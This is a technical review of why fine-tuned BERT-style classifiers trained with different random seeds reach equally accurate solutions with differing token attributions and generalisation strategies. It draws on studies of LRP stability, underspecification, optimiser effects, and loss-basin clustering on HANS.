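| 50 most accurate | 95.7–96.6 | 0.562 | 0.070 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The correlation is around 0.15 for the first text and 0.4 for the second. These values are close to the average correlation between two runs, so what the runs share accounts for only about 15% of the variation in a typical run's scores for the first text and about 40% for the second. The difference between the texts is unlikely to come from how the researchers happened to group the explanations, because the 95% intervals for the 100 most accurate models (0.07 to 0.23 and 0.35 to 0.49) do not overlap.

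The researchers also drew box plots of every token's scores across 100 models. Every token in both texts scored above zero in at least some models, so a reader with all 100 explanations could find some support for the importance of any word. Some words, however, received high scores much more often than others.

This evidence is strong for the two texts but weak for texts in general. Both texts are news, and the researchers called the correlations a first informal analysis.

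### Were the models equally accurate?

The claim that these models are equivalent depends on the study's z-test, which a group passes if z is below 1.96. The test has several weaknesses.

A pass does not establish that the accuracies are equal. To show that they are nearly equal, a researcher would have to choose a tolerance in advance, such as one percentage point, and show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within it. If each model had its own 1,000 test articles and an accuracy of about 95%, the interval would extend about 1.9 points on either side of the observed gap, which is too wide to establish equality to within one point.

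The printed p-values for the three "most accurate" groups are also wrong. They are far too high, while those for all 200 models and for the three "closest" groups follow from the formula. The 150 most accurate models pass the test according to the printed p-value of 0.086, but the formula gives a z of 2.52 and a p-value of 0.006, so they fail. The 100 most accurate models still pass, but only narrowly, with a z of 1.94. This matters for later work because Bogaert and colleagues also used the 100 most accurate models in their 2025 paper on stability metrics. Bogaert's 2025 thesis reprints the incorrect p-values.

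The formula also has a problem that works in the opposite direction, because it includes the random error of only one of the two proportions. The usual test includes the error of both, which doubles the variance, so every z in the study is about 1.4 times too large. With the usual formula, z falls to 1.78 for the 150 most accurate models and 1.37 for the 100 most accurate, and both groups pass.

Neither version accounts for the researchers choosing the best and worst models after seeing the results. In a large group, these two will have quite different scores even if all the models are equally good. If 200 models with the same true accuracy were each tested on a separate set of 1,000 articles, the expected gap between the best and worst would be about 3.8 points, slightly more than the observed gap of 3.5.

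All the models were tested on the same articles, so a paired test would be more suitable. McNemar's test, for example, uses only the articles that exactly one of the two models gets right. Suppose that two models have accuracies of 95.4% and 96.6% on 1,000 articles, so the second gets 12 more right. If exactly one of them is right on 20 articles, the split must be 16 to 4, and z is 12/√20, or 2.68, which is significant. If exactly one is right on 60 articles, the split is 36 to 24, and z is 12/√60, or 1.55, which is not. The two accuracies alone are therefore not enough to determine whether the models differ significantly.

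These problems weaken the label "equivalent" more than the finding about explanations. The correlations barely differ between groups that pass the test and groups that fail it. The 50 closest models differ by at most 0.3 points in accuracy, yet their explanations agree slightly less than those of all 200, so differences in accuracy can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

### A study that found only a limited effect

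Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They fine-tuned BERT on four sentiment tasks, retrained each model once with a different initialisation, and correlated the two models' token scores. They used four attribution methods: gradient saliency, gradient times input, LRP, and attention tracing, which follows only attention weights back to the tokens.

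| | Film-review sentences | Tweets | IMDB reviews | Yelp restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Gradient × input | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| LRP | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Attention tracing | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Wu and Ong concluded that random initialisation affects the scores only to a limited extent, with longer texts suffering more.

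Wu and Ong's results are easier to reconcile with Zafar and colleagues' than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both teams tested gradient saliency with BERT on IMDB reviews and scored tokens by the length of the gradient. Wu and Ong found a correlation of 0.81, and Zafar and colleagues found a Jaccard value of 0.72, which means that about 84% of the top tokens were the same. Those figures could easily describe the same level of agreement, but Zafar and colleagues were disappointed because they compared theirs with perfect agreement, while Wu and Ong considered their correlation high. Wu and Ong had no classifier with a random head for comparison, so some of their high correlations may also come from the shared encoder.

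Wu and Ong's LRP correlations range from 0.79 to 0.89, while those from UCLouvain are 0.15 and 0.4, and this gap is much harder to explain. Both teams used the same measure, Pearson's correlation, and similar training. They each fine-tuned a base-size encoder with a learning rate of 0.00002, small batches and 10% dropout. Text length doesn't explain the gap either, since the two French texts were short and Wu and Ong found better agreement on short texts.

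Bogaert and colleagues (2025) point out that Wu and Ong used only two seeds and did not check that the models were equivalent or that they gave each text the same label. Using two seeds makes the estimate less certain, because a pair of runs can happen to be very similar, like seeds 1 and 2 in the example of the socialist opposition's motion. But Wu and Ong found high correlations on all four tasks, each with its own pair of models, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The missing checks don't explain the high correlations either, because including models with different accuracies, or texts with different predicted labels, would normally make explanations agree less.

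Other differences in design are more promising:

- **The version of LRP.** Wu and Ong used an older set of rules and added up the absolute values of each token's components. Their scores therefore measure how strongly a token matters but not whether it counts for or against the label. The UCLouvain group used the 2021 version for Transformers, which combines relevance with gradients and attention. Two runs could agree about which tokens matter while disagreeing about their direction.
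- **The way of combining texts.** Wu and Ong don't state whether they calculated a correlation for each text or put the tokens of all texts together. Putting them together can raise the result, because some texts may have higher scores than others in both models. For example, if such shared differences between texts make up half of the total variance, a correlation of 0.5 within texts becomes 0.75 overall. The UCLouvain figures each come from a single text.
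- **The task.** Individual words such as "superb" often give away the sentiment of a review, whereas the difference between news and opinion depends more on style.

The published figures don't show how much each of these contributes. Running both versions of LRP on the same pairs of models and calculating the correlation for each text would answer much of the question.

### Repeats and newer results

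Other researchers have since repeated Zafar and colleagues' tests. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) applied them to whole sentences as well as tokens. With BERT on IMDB reviews, two trained models agreed more on sentence scores than on token scores. Sentence scores also overlapped less than token scores between a trained model and a classifier with a random head, and in almost half of the reviews these two had no top sentences in common.

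*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023), by a different team, used four runs and scores derived from attention weights. The first two ordinary models had Jaccard@25% values of 0.33 to 0.44 with each other and with the other trained models, and 0.27 and 0.17 with a random-head classifier. These values are all lower than Zafar and colleagues' averages for saliency, but the trained models clearly agree more with each other than with the random head. The near-tie that Zafar and colleagues found for saliency therefore does not hold for all explanations of fine-tuned encoders.

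*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) uses a harder test, comparing ten BERT models that come from separate pretraining runs and so don't share an encoder. The paper's own attribution method, which tracks how each layer mixes information from different tokens, gave more similar explanations across the models than gradient methods did. However, these models differ in pretraining as well as fine-tuning, so the results don't show how much explanations vary when only the fine-tuning seed changes.

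The newest results on text come mainly from UCLouvain. In a 2026 paper, Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT another 100 times, on 8,000 articles from four Belgian news outlets, and explained the predictions for ten excerpts of 69 to 129 tokens. The correlation with the mean explanation was between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion. On the scale of the 2023 study, these ranges are roughly 0.36 to 0.64 for news and 0.16 to 0.25 for opinion. The 2023 value of 0.4 is within the new range for news, but the value of 0.15 for the first text is well below it, so that text may have been unusually unstable. For every excerpt, agreement was lower on the single most important word than on the full list of scores.

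The 2026 study also shows that models with similar accuracy can differ in their predictions. All 100 models gave the same label to eight of the ten excerpts. They split 96 to 4 on another excerpt, and on the last one, from an opinion article, 43 predicted "opinion" and 57 predicted "news". For these two excerpts, the researchers measured agreement using only the correct predictions.

Loncour and colleagues extended the work to English in March 2026, with 200 RoBERTa runs on abstracts of scientific papers. Explanations again depended on the seed, so the effect is not limited to French or to CamemBERT. But when they trained models on artificial sentences in which a single first name determined the label, the explanations agreed almost perfectly across seeds, even with full fine-tuning and LRP.

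Independent evidence from the same period is limited for text. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, but its survey covered gradient-boosted decision trees, not fine-tuned encoders.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), who are also outside UCLouvain, trained 100 neural networks for each setting on tables of data and on images. They also found that models with similar accuracy can rely on different features. Having more near-best models did not necessarily mean less agreement between their explanations. These networks did not share a pretrained encoder, so the amount of disagreement may differ for fine-tuned text classifiers.

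## Why does fine-tuning from the same weights end in many solutions?

Many different sets of classifier weights can fit the same labelled examples about equally well, so the set that training arrives at depends on where it starts and the route it takes. As Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) explain in *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, slightly different starting weights can then lead to different solutions, which they call under-specification.

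### Directions that the data leave open

The phrase "according to" and the news agency's name from the earlier example might always appear together in the training articles too. A classifier with one weight for each would then receive the input (1, 1) for every news article. If the correct output is 1, any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, including (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (3, −2).

Gradient descent always changes the two weights by the same amount because their inputs are identical, so the difference between them never changes. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and a run that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8). Both give the correct output for every training article, but the first relies mostly on the phrase and the second mostly on the agency.

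Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) give the general argument in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. If a model's output is w·x and its total loss is L(w) = Σ ℓ(w·xₙ, yₙ), the gradient is

∇L(w) = Σ ℓ′(w·xₙ, yₙ) xₙ

Each term is a number multiplied by a training input, so the gradient is always a weighted sum of training inputs. Now take any direction u at right angles to all of them, so that u·xₙ = 0 for every n. Then u·∇L(w) = 0, and after any number of steps t

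u·w(t) = u·w(0)

In the example, u is (1, −1). Moving the weights along u changes no training prediction, and gradient descent never moves them in that direction. If the loss reaches zero, the weights end at the zero-loss solution closest to where they started. Step size and the choice of batches do not change which solution this is. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) points out that the argument applies to many loss functions besides squared error.

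Weight decay changes this result because it shrinks every weight a little at each step, including along u, so the starting value gradually fades. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that in linear regression, a small penalty of this kind brings gradient descent to almost the same solution from any starting point. But the fading can be very slow. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) used a learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.01 in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*. With these settings, each step removes at most 0.00002 × 0.01 of what is left, so the 4,000 steps of a UCLouvain run would remove less than 0.1% of the starting value.

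Adam, the usual optimiser for fine-tuning, also breaks the rule, because it rescales each weight's steps according to that weight's past gradients. With an input of (1, 2), the second weight's gradient is twice the first's, yet Adam's first step is about the same size for both. Adam can therefore move the weights in directions that plain gradient descent never does. The starting point still matters. In the example with input (1, 1), both weights have the same gradients throughout, so Adam, like plain gradient descent, preserves the difference between them. Gunasekar and colleagues found that AdaGrad, a related method, reaches a solution that depends on the starting conditions and the step size.

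### From two weights to 110 million

A frozen encoder with a single-layer head is a linear model whose inputs are the text vectors. The vectors from 8,000 training articles will normally span all 768 dimensions, so the seed will have little effect on the final head if training continues long enough. A head with a hidden layer, like the one Zafar and colleagues used, is not linear and can have more than one solution even on a frozen encoder.

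Full fine-tuning leaves far more room. Near its starting weights θ₀, a network behaves approximately like a linear model:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) now takes the place of the input. With two classes, only the difference between the logits affects the loss, so 8,000 articles give at most 8,000 of these gradient vectors. The encoder has 110 million weights, which leaves more than 99.99% of the directions in weight space unconstrained.

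This approximation is not always accurate. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested it on 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* and found that it often describes fine-tuning well when the task is framed as filling in a missing word, as in pretraining. This finding may not apply to a classifier with a new random head. The count of directions is therefore a guide to how much freedom there is, but it can't predict where a run will end.

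Part of the argument still holds exactly in a simple two-layer model. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analyse a linear encoder B followed by a head v, with output vᵀBx. The gradient for the encoder is proportional to

v × (prediction errors) × (training inputs)

If a direction u is at right angles to all the training inputs, this gradient doesn't change Bu, so the encoder's response to u stays the same.

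On its own, this would make runs more alike, because every run starts with the same encoder and so keeps the same response to u. The seed affects the encoder through the other factor, v. The head's weights, which differ in every run, determine the direction in which the text vectors move.

### The first steps through a random head

Take a single news article with text vector z. Call the head's two rows w_news and w_opinion, and let p be the predicted probability that the article is news. By the chain rule, the loss falls fastest when z moves along

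(1 − p)(w_news − w_opinion)

The first factor is the prediction error, which is usually substantial before training because the head has learned nothing about the task. The second factor is the difference between two random rows. It sets the direction in which every news article moves, and opinion pieces move in the opposite direction.

Different seeds push the text vector in different random directions, which are usually almost perpendicular. The squared components of a unit vector add up to 1, so across 768 dimensions they average 1/768. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(1/768), or about 0.036. About 95% of pairs have a cosine between −0.07 and 0.07, which corresponds to angles between 86 and 94 degrees.

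The push is not quite the same as the movement, because training adjusts the encoder's weights and the text vector moves only as a result. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) work out this movement in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*. For a single-layer head W, a small step of gradient descent changes the vector of text j by approximately

(γ/N) Σ κ(j,n) Wᵀ(yₙ − pₙ)

Here γ is the learning rate, N is the number of training texts, and yₙ − pₙ is the prediction error for text n. The matrix κ(j,n) describes how an adjustment made for text n moves the vector of text j. At the start of fine-tuning, it depends only on the pretrained encoder and the two texts, so it is the same for every seed. If the encoder can move its vectors much more easily in some directions than in others, the movements under two seeds can be more similar, or more nearly opposite, than expected from a standard deviation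 of 0.036. If it could move them in only ten directions, all equally easily, the standard deviation would be 1/√10, or about 0.32, and the average would still be zero.

The head also learns during these steps. Its "news" row moves towards the vectors of news articles and its "opinion" row towards those of opinion pieces. These vectors are initially the same for every seed, so the heads become more alike and start to push the encoder in more similar directions, but by then the encoder has already moved. Ren and colleagues found in image experiments that the head's direction changed a lot early in fine-tuning if it started at random, but very little if they had first trained it for 1,024 epochs. They describe the encoder's movement under a random head as unpredictable, especially in the early updates.

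To measure how much the starting head matters, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned an image network to recognise types of animals and recorded how far its feature vectors moved. The vectors moved 0.0188 on average with a random head and 0.0011 with a head trained beforehand, about 17 times less. Training the head first therefore avoided most of the movement in that experiment, though the result may differ for text.

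Later training may not correct a small early difference. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Butterfly Effect* by making two copies of a network, slightly altering one, and training both with the same data order and noise. In image networks trained from scratch, altering a single weight at the start was enough to produce clearly different solutions. A similar change had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training.

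Pretrained networks were far more stable, but the timing of a change still affected them. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on five language tasks, earlier changes consistently left the copies further apart, measured by how much the loss rises along a straight line between their weights. More pretraining did not reliably reduce this separation, and on two of the tasks it was largest for the fully pretrained encoder. A new seed also disturbs the network more than altering one weight does, because it replaces every weight in the head.

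### Example order, dropout and short training

In the linear model, the order of the examples affects the final solution only if training stops before the loss reaches zero. Suppose one example has input (1, 0) and target 1, and another has input (1, 1) and target 0. Only the weights (1, −1) fit both. Training starts from (0, 0) and, for each example in turn, adds half the error (target minus prediction) to each weight whose input is 1. After one pass, the weights are (0.25, −0.25) if the first example comes first, and (0.5, 0) if it comes second. With further passes, both runs would converge to (1, −1).

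Fine-tuning is usually short. The UCLouvain runs used each article only twice, and Mosbach and colleagues' default setting used each example three times. In that default setting, the learning rate rose during the first 10% of steps and then fell to zero, so an example's influence depended on when it came up.

Dropout adds variation even if two runs have the same head and the same data order, because it randomly changes the gradient at each step. Fixing the seed does not always remove all randomness either. Bethard (2022) notes in *We need to talk about random seeds* that some software has given different results with the same seed, especially on graphics processors.

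In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) found that the scale of an image network's starting weights affected test accuracy much less with Adam than with plain gradient descent. They trained networks whose starting weights ranged from very small to very large. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points across these scales, even though every setting reached at least 99.5% training accuracy. Extending training to 5,000 epochs barely reduced the gap. With Adam, the gap was only 4.3 points.

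This result doesn't carry over directly to fine-tuning. Das and colleagues varied the scale of the starting weights, whereas a new seed keeps the scale and changes the individual values. Two runs can end up unaffected by their starting scale and still reach different solutions. In fact, Kwok and colleagues found that Adam made image networks more likely to separate after a small change.

Fine-tuning is also much shorter. Das and colleagues propose that, under Adam, the influence of the starting scale fades as the sum of the learning rates over all steps grows. This sum is roughly 58 for their Adam runs at a batch size of 128. When fine-tuning for 4,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, it is at most 0.08. The networks are too different for an exact comparison, but with a sum several hundred times smaller, there is little reason to expect fine-tuning to erase the influence of its starting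 point.

### How much comes from the head and how much from the order?

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) separated these two sources in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They gave the head and the example order separate seeds and fine-tuned BERT-large with every combination, for 2,100 runs in all. They used 25 seeds of each kind, or 625 runs per task, on three small tasks: recognising paraphrases (MRPC), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). On a larger task, classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST), they used 15 seeds of each kind, or 225 runs.

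The table shows the standard deviation of the validation score. A perfect score is 1, so 0.06 on RTE is six percentage points.

| | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same head, different orders | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.090 | 0.0028 |
| Same order, different heads | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.0024 |
| Both different | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.101 | 0.0028 |

Dodge and colleagues concluded that the head and the order contribute comparably, although the random head makes up only 0.0006% of the model's weights. Fixing either one removes very little of the variation. The variances in the first two rows add up to about 1.7 to 1.9 times the variance in the third. If the head and the order acted independently, the sum would equal the variance in the third row. By this rough calculation, around 70% to 85% of the variance comes from the particular combination of head and order, or from randomness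 that neither seed controls.

A starting head is therefore rarely good or bad in itself. Dodge and colleagues did find that some heads tended to do better than others, and one ranked among the top three on all four tasks. However, they chose the best and worst seeds for their significance tests after seeing the results, which exaggerates the evidence for such differences.

Later studies support the idea that almost any source of randomness is enough to make training runs differ. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) repeated earlier experiments and attributed the variation to extreme sensitivity to starting conditions, regardless of which random factor changed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models from scratch and found a standard deviation in loss of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only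 the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from just five models, but the pattern is the same as for BERT. Fixing the head's starting weights while leaving the data order random should therefore leave most of the variation in place.

### Failed runs are a separate problem

Much of the variation on Dodge and colleagues' three small tasks came from failed runs, which did little better than always choosing the most common label. On SST, which had a much larger training set, the standard deviation was only 0.28 percentage points.

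To find out why runs fail, Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and a related encoder, ALBERT-large. In failed runs, the training loss hardly moved from its starting level because the gradients almost vanished in the lower layers. The top layers kept changing, but most of the encoder received almost no signal from the labels. In a successful run, the gradients were also small for about the first 70 steps, but then they grew, and by the end they were nearly a hundred times larger than in a failed run.

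One cause was a detail of the optimiser. Adam keeps running averages of the gradients and their squares, both of which start at zero and are therefore too low at first. The standard method corrects for this by multiplying the learning rate at step t by

√(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

BERT's original optimiser omitted this correction. With the usual values of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the factor is 0.32 at step 1, 0.15 at step 10 and 0.80 at step 1,000. Without the correction, the tenth step is about six and a half times larger than it should be, while the head is still close to random.

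Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 epochs instead of 3. The table gives the average score out of 100 over 25 seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 50.9 (4.5) | 84.0 (3.9) | 45.6 (25.6) |
| Correction and longer training | 67.3 (2.7) | 90.3 (0.8) | 62.1 (1.8) |

The fall in standard deviation understates the improvement on RTE. The original runs averaged 50.9%, below the 53% a classifier would get by always choosing the more common label, so many of them probably failed. Runs that fail in the same way have similar scores, which keeps the standard deviation low.

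*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020), which appeared at about the same time, also identified the missing correction as a main cause of instability. Restoring the correction greatly reduced the variation across 50 seeds on four small datasets.

Mosbach and colleagues rejected two popular explanations for failed fine-tuning runs. The first is catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning destroys what the encoder learned in pretraining. To test this, they restored the pretrained weights one layer at a time, from the top down, in three failed and three successful runs. Restoring about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the encoder's ability to predict missing words. Successful runs showed some forgetting too, though much less. The failed runs had not learned the new task at all, so the researchers concluded that poor optimisation had caused the forgetting.

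Small datasets, the second proposed explanation, lower accuracy, but they cause failed runs mainly because a fixed number of epochs then means fewer training steps. Mosbach and colleagues cut three training sets to 1,000 examples and trained for three epochs, and many more runs failed. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have required, the variation returned almost to its original level and only one run failed, on CoLA. Average scores were still lower than with the full data.

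Fine-tuning still sometimes fails. *Persuasion Index* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa with ten seeds on several datasets. On one dataset, accuracy averaged 69.7% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. On another, one run identified no positive examples correctly.

These failures can't explain why attributions differ between equally accurate models. A developer would spot a failed run by its accuracy and discard it. The 200 CamemBERT runs at UCLouvain all had accuracies above 93%, and they used a base-size encoder. Mosbach and colleagues left BERT-base out of their main results because neither they nor earlier researchers had found it unstable. Fixing the optimiser prevents failed runs, but the successful runs still differ from one another.

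### Differences between successful runs

After Mosbach and colleagues solved the optimisation problem, runs with almost the same training loss still differed in validation accuracy. Some models had losses as low as 0.00001, so they fitted the training examples almost perfectly. The remaining standard deviation on RTE was 2.7 points, or only seven or eight of its 278 validation examples, but it shows that a near-perfect fit does not lead to a single solution.

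For base-size encoders, even the differences in accuracy between runs depend partly on which examples are in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* estimated that, for BERT-base on MRPC, the standard deviation of the error rate across runs would fall from 0.80 points on the actual test set to 0.21 points on unlimited data. For BERT-large, it would fall only from 2.24 to 2.08. The BERT-base runs were therefore almost equally good overall, but they still made different mistakes on individual texts.

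In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) suggested that fine-tuning ends in different solutions because many are probably equally attractive. Their 100 BERT classifiers had accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary validation sentences but differed widely on unusual ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) later found a similar pattern in other models. Starting weights and data order had equal influence on how the models handled unfamiliar inputs, and neither affected accuracy on familiar ones.

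The pretrained weights can matter more than the fine-tuning seed. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small Transformers on artificial statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but after fine-tuning on a new geometry task, their accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 different data orders each, and found that the fine-tuning seed usually made much less difference than the pretraining seed.

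Those fine-tuning seeds changed only the data order, so the experiment does not show how much variation a random head would have added. Runs that start from one downloaded encoder also lack this source of variation. Yang and Park's result does suggest that how much such runs vary could depend on which pretrained encoder they share.

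## Do equally accurate models rely on different evidence?

Two equally accurate classifiers may get different attributions because they depend on different evidence, or because the attribution method exaggerates small differences between them. Token scores alone can't show which of these is the cause. A more direct test compares the classifiers' predictions on texts where different kinds of evidence support different labels.

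### One hundred classifiers and a shortcut

McCoy and colleagues applied this kind of test to their 100 BERT classifiers, which differed only in the head's starting weights and the order of the training examples. The classifiers learned natural language inference from a large collection of examples called MNLI. In this task, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither.

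The classifiers were all about 84% accurate on ordinary validation pairs. On average, two classifiers agreed on the label for 93.1% of these 9,815 pairs. If their errors had been independent, with the two possible wrong labels equally likely, they would have agreed on about 72%. All 100 classifiers were right on 6,526 pairs and wrong on 526.

The researchers then used HANS, a diagnostic set designed to reveal shortcuts. One shortcut, lexical overlap, is the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. For example, a classifier using this shortcut would answer "entailment" for the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the hypothesis does not follow. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

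On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the 100 classifiers. The table gives the results for all five types of false hypothesis that reuse the premise's words in a different arrangement.

| Construction | Premise | False hypothesis | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
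| Preposition | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 1 | 4 |

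The passive sentences are an exception, because all 100 classifiers failed on them. The seed therefore has a large effect on results for some constructions and almost none for others.

Sentences of one type share the same structure, so a slightly stronger general tendency to answer "entailment" could change many labels at once. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found some support for this in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, where classifiers that did better on false hypotheses tended to do worse on true ones. But a general tendency can't be the whole explanation. HANS also contains true hypotheses made up of the premise's words, and every classifier got at least 93% of these right. The classifier that did best on the false hypotheses got 55% right, so it answered "entailment" for 45% of the false ones and at least 93% of the true ones. It must have used some information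 besides the shared words. The worst classifier got only 5% of the false hypotheses right and barely distinguished them from the true ones, answering "entailment" for 95% of the false ones and at most 98% of the true ones.

Underspecification is a general explanation for such results. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They consider this a key reason why models can do unexpectedly badly in real use. In MNLI, many pairs can be labelled correctly from either word overlap or sentence structure, so training does not determine which one a classifier will use. Ordinary validation pairs have the same ambiguity, so accuracy on them doesn't show which one it uses.

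### Two basins

McCoy and colleagues suggested that their classifiers had ended in different minima of the loss, but they did not examine the loss between them. Juneja and colleagues did this for the same 100 classifiers, using linear interpolation, which mixes the weights of two models A and B in varying proportions:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

The result is model A at α = 1 and model B at α = 0, and every weight is halfway between the two at α = 0.5. The researchers computed the loss at α intervals of 0.1, using 512 ordinary validation examples. The two models are in the same basin if the loss stays low all the way, but a barrier separates them if it rises in between.

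The barrier height is the largest amount by which the loss on this path exceeds a straight line drawn between the losses of the two models:

BH(A, B) = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

The barrier height can underestimate the separation between two models if the loss first falls as the path moves away from each model. Suppose the losses at five equally spaced points on the path are 0.4, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The barrier height is only 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. But between the second and fourth points, the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and falls again, which is a barrier of 0.3. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap as the largest barrier height on any stretch of the path, here 0.3. The convexity gap separated the classifiers into clearer groups than the barrier height did.

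The five classifiers that did best on the false lexical-overlap hypotheses were well connected to one another, and so were the five that did worst. Between the two groups, the loss on ordinary MNLI examples rose. When the researchers grouped all 100 classifiers by convexity gap, they found one large cluster and a small one of 12:

| | Large cluster | Small cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 88 | 12 |
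| Mean accuracy on MNLI (%) | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| Mean accuracy on false lexical-overlap hypotheses (%) | 30.1 | 9.6 |

No classifier in the small cluster got more than about 16% of the false hypotheses right. The clusters predicted these scores much better than how steeply the loss rises around a single model, which is often linked to how well the model generalises.

A second shortcut, the constituent shortcut, helps explain what separates the clusters. A classifier that uses it treats a premise as entailing every complete clause inside it. For example, it would wrongly predict that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept". A classifier has to recognise clauses to make this mistake systematically. The small cluster tended to make it less often than the large cluster, despite doing worse on lexical overlap. Juneja and colleagues concluded that the small cluster uses something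 close to a bag-of-words strategy, which ignores word order, while the large cluster is sensitive to syntax. The large cluster is still unreliable, with an average of 30.1%, well below chance.

The clusters differ slightly in accuracy. Under UCLouvain's z-test, two classifiers with the clusters' mean accuracies would count as equivalent (z ≈ 1.36), but the 100 classifiers as a group would not, because their accuracies range from 83.6% to 84.8% (z ≈ 3.3). Juneja and colleagues considered whether the small cluster might simply contain worse models. Their main argument against this is that classifiers with higher MNLI accuracy tend to do worse on the constituent cases, so general quality can't explain both results.

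Classifiers with different strategies seem to share most of their processing and differ mainly in the last few layers. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the lower layers of one classifier to the upper layers of another without further training. They used the ten classifiers that did best on the lexical-overlap cases and the ten that did worst. If two classifiers' internal vectors are interchangeable at the join, the combination should be about as accurate as the originals. Joins in the first three quarters of the network barely reduced accuracy for any pair. Later joins reduced it sharply, but only when the two classifiers came from different groups.

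### Does a run stay in its basin?

Juneja and colleagues tested whether further training would move classifiers from the small cluster to the large one. They used a different task, recognising whether two questions on Quora are duplicates (QQP). They fine-tuned 100 BERT classifiers, again found two clusters, and compared the clusters at three stages of training. Some classifiers near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, while those near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. The researchers concluded that a basin can trap a classifier during training. However, the QQP runs lasted only three epochs, and the researchers did not show that the 12 bag-of-words classifiers on MNLI would have stayed in their cluster if trained for longer.

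Training runs do not always settle on one strategy. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) studied language models that could follow either a rule based on the hierarchical structure of sentences or a simpler one based on linear word order. Training loss and ordinary accuracy were stable and similar for all seeds. Accuracy on unfamiliar sentences also stabilized with some seeds, but with others it kept rising and falling between checkpoints taken every 2,000 steps. In such an unstable run, the finished model's strategy depends partly on when training stops.

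### Limits of the two-basin account

The link between basins and strategies is weaker on QQP than on MNLI. The two clusters scored 43.6 and 42.4 out of 100 on the QQP diagnostic set, which consists of questions with their words rearranged, and 87.9 and 87.2 on ordinary questions. Relative to the spread of scores within the larger cluster, the clusters differed more on ordinary questions than on the diagnostic set. Juneja and colleagues accept that sensitivity to word order may not correctly describe how these clusters differ.

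On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA), 47 of 48 classifiers were in one basin. The other classifier had about average accuracy on ordinary examples but outperformed all the rest on sentences from unfamiliar sources. This fits the general pattern, but it is only one classifier.

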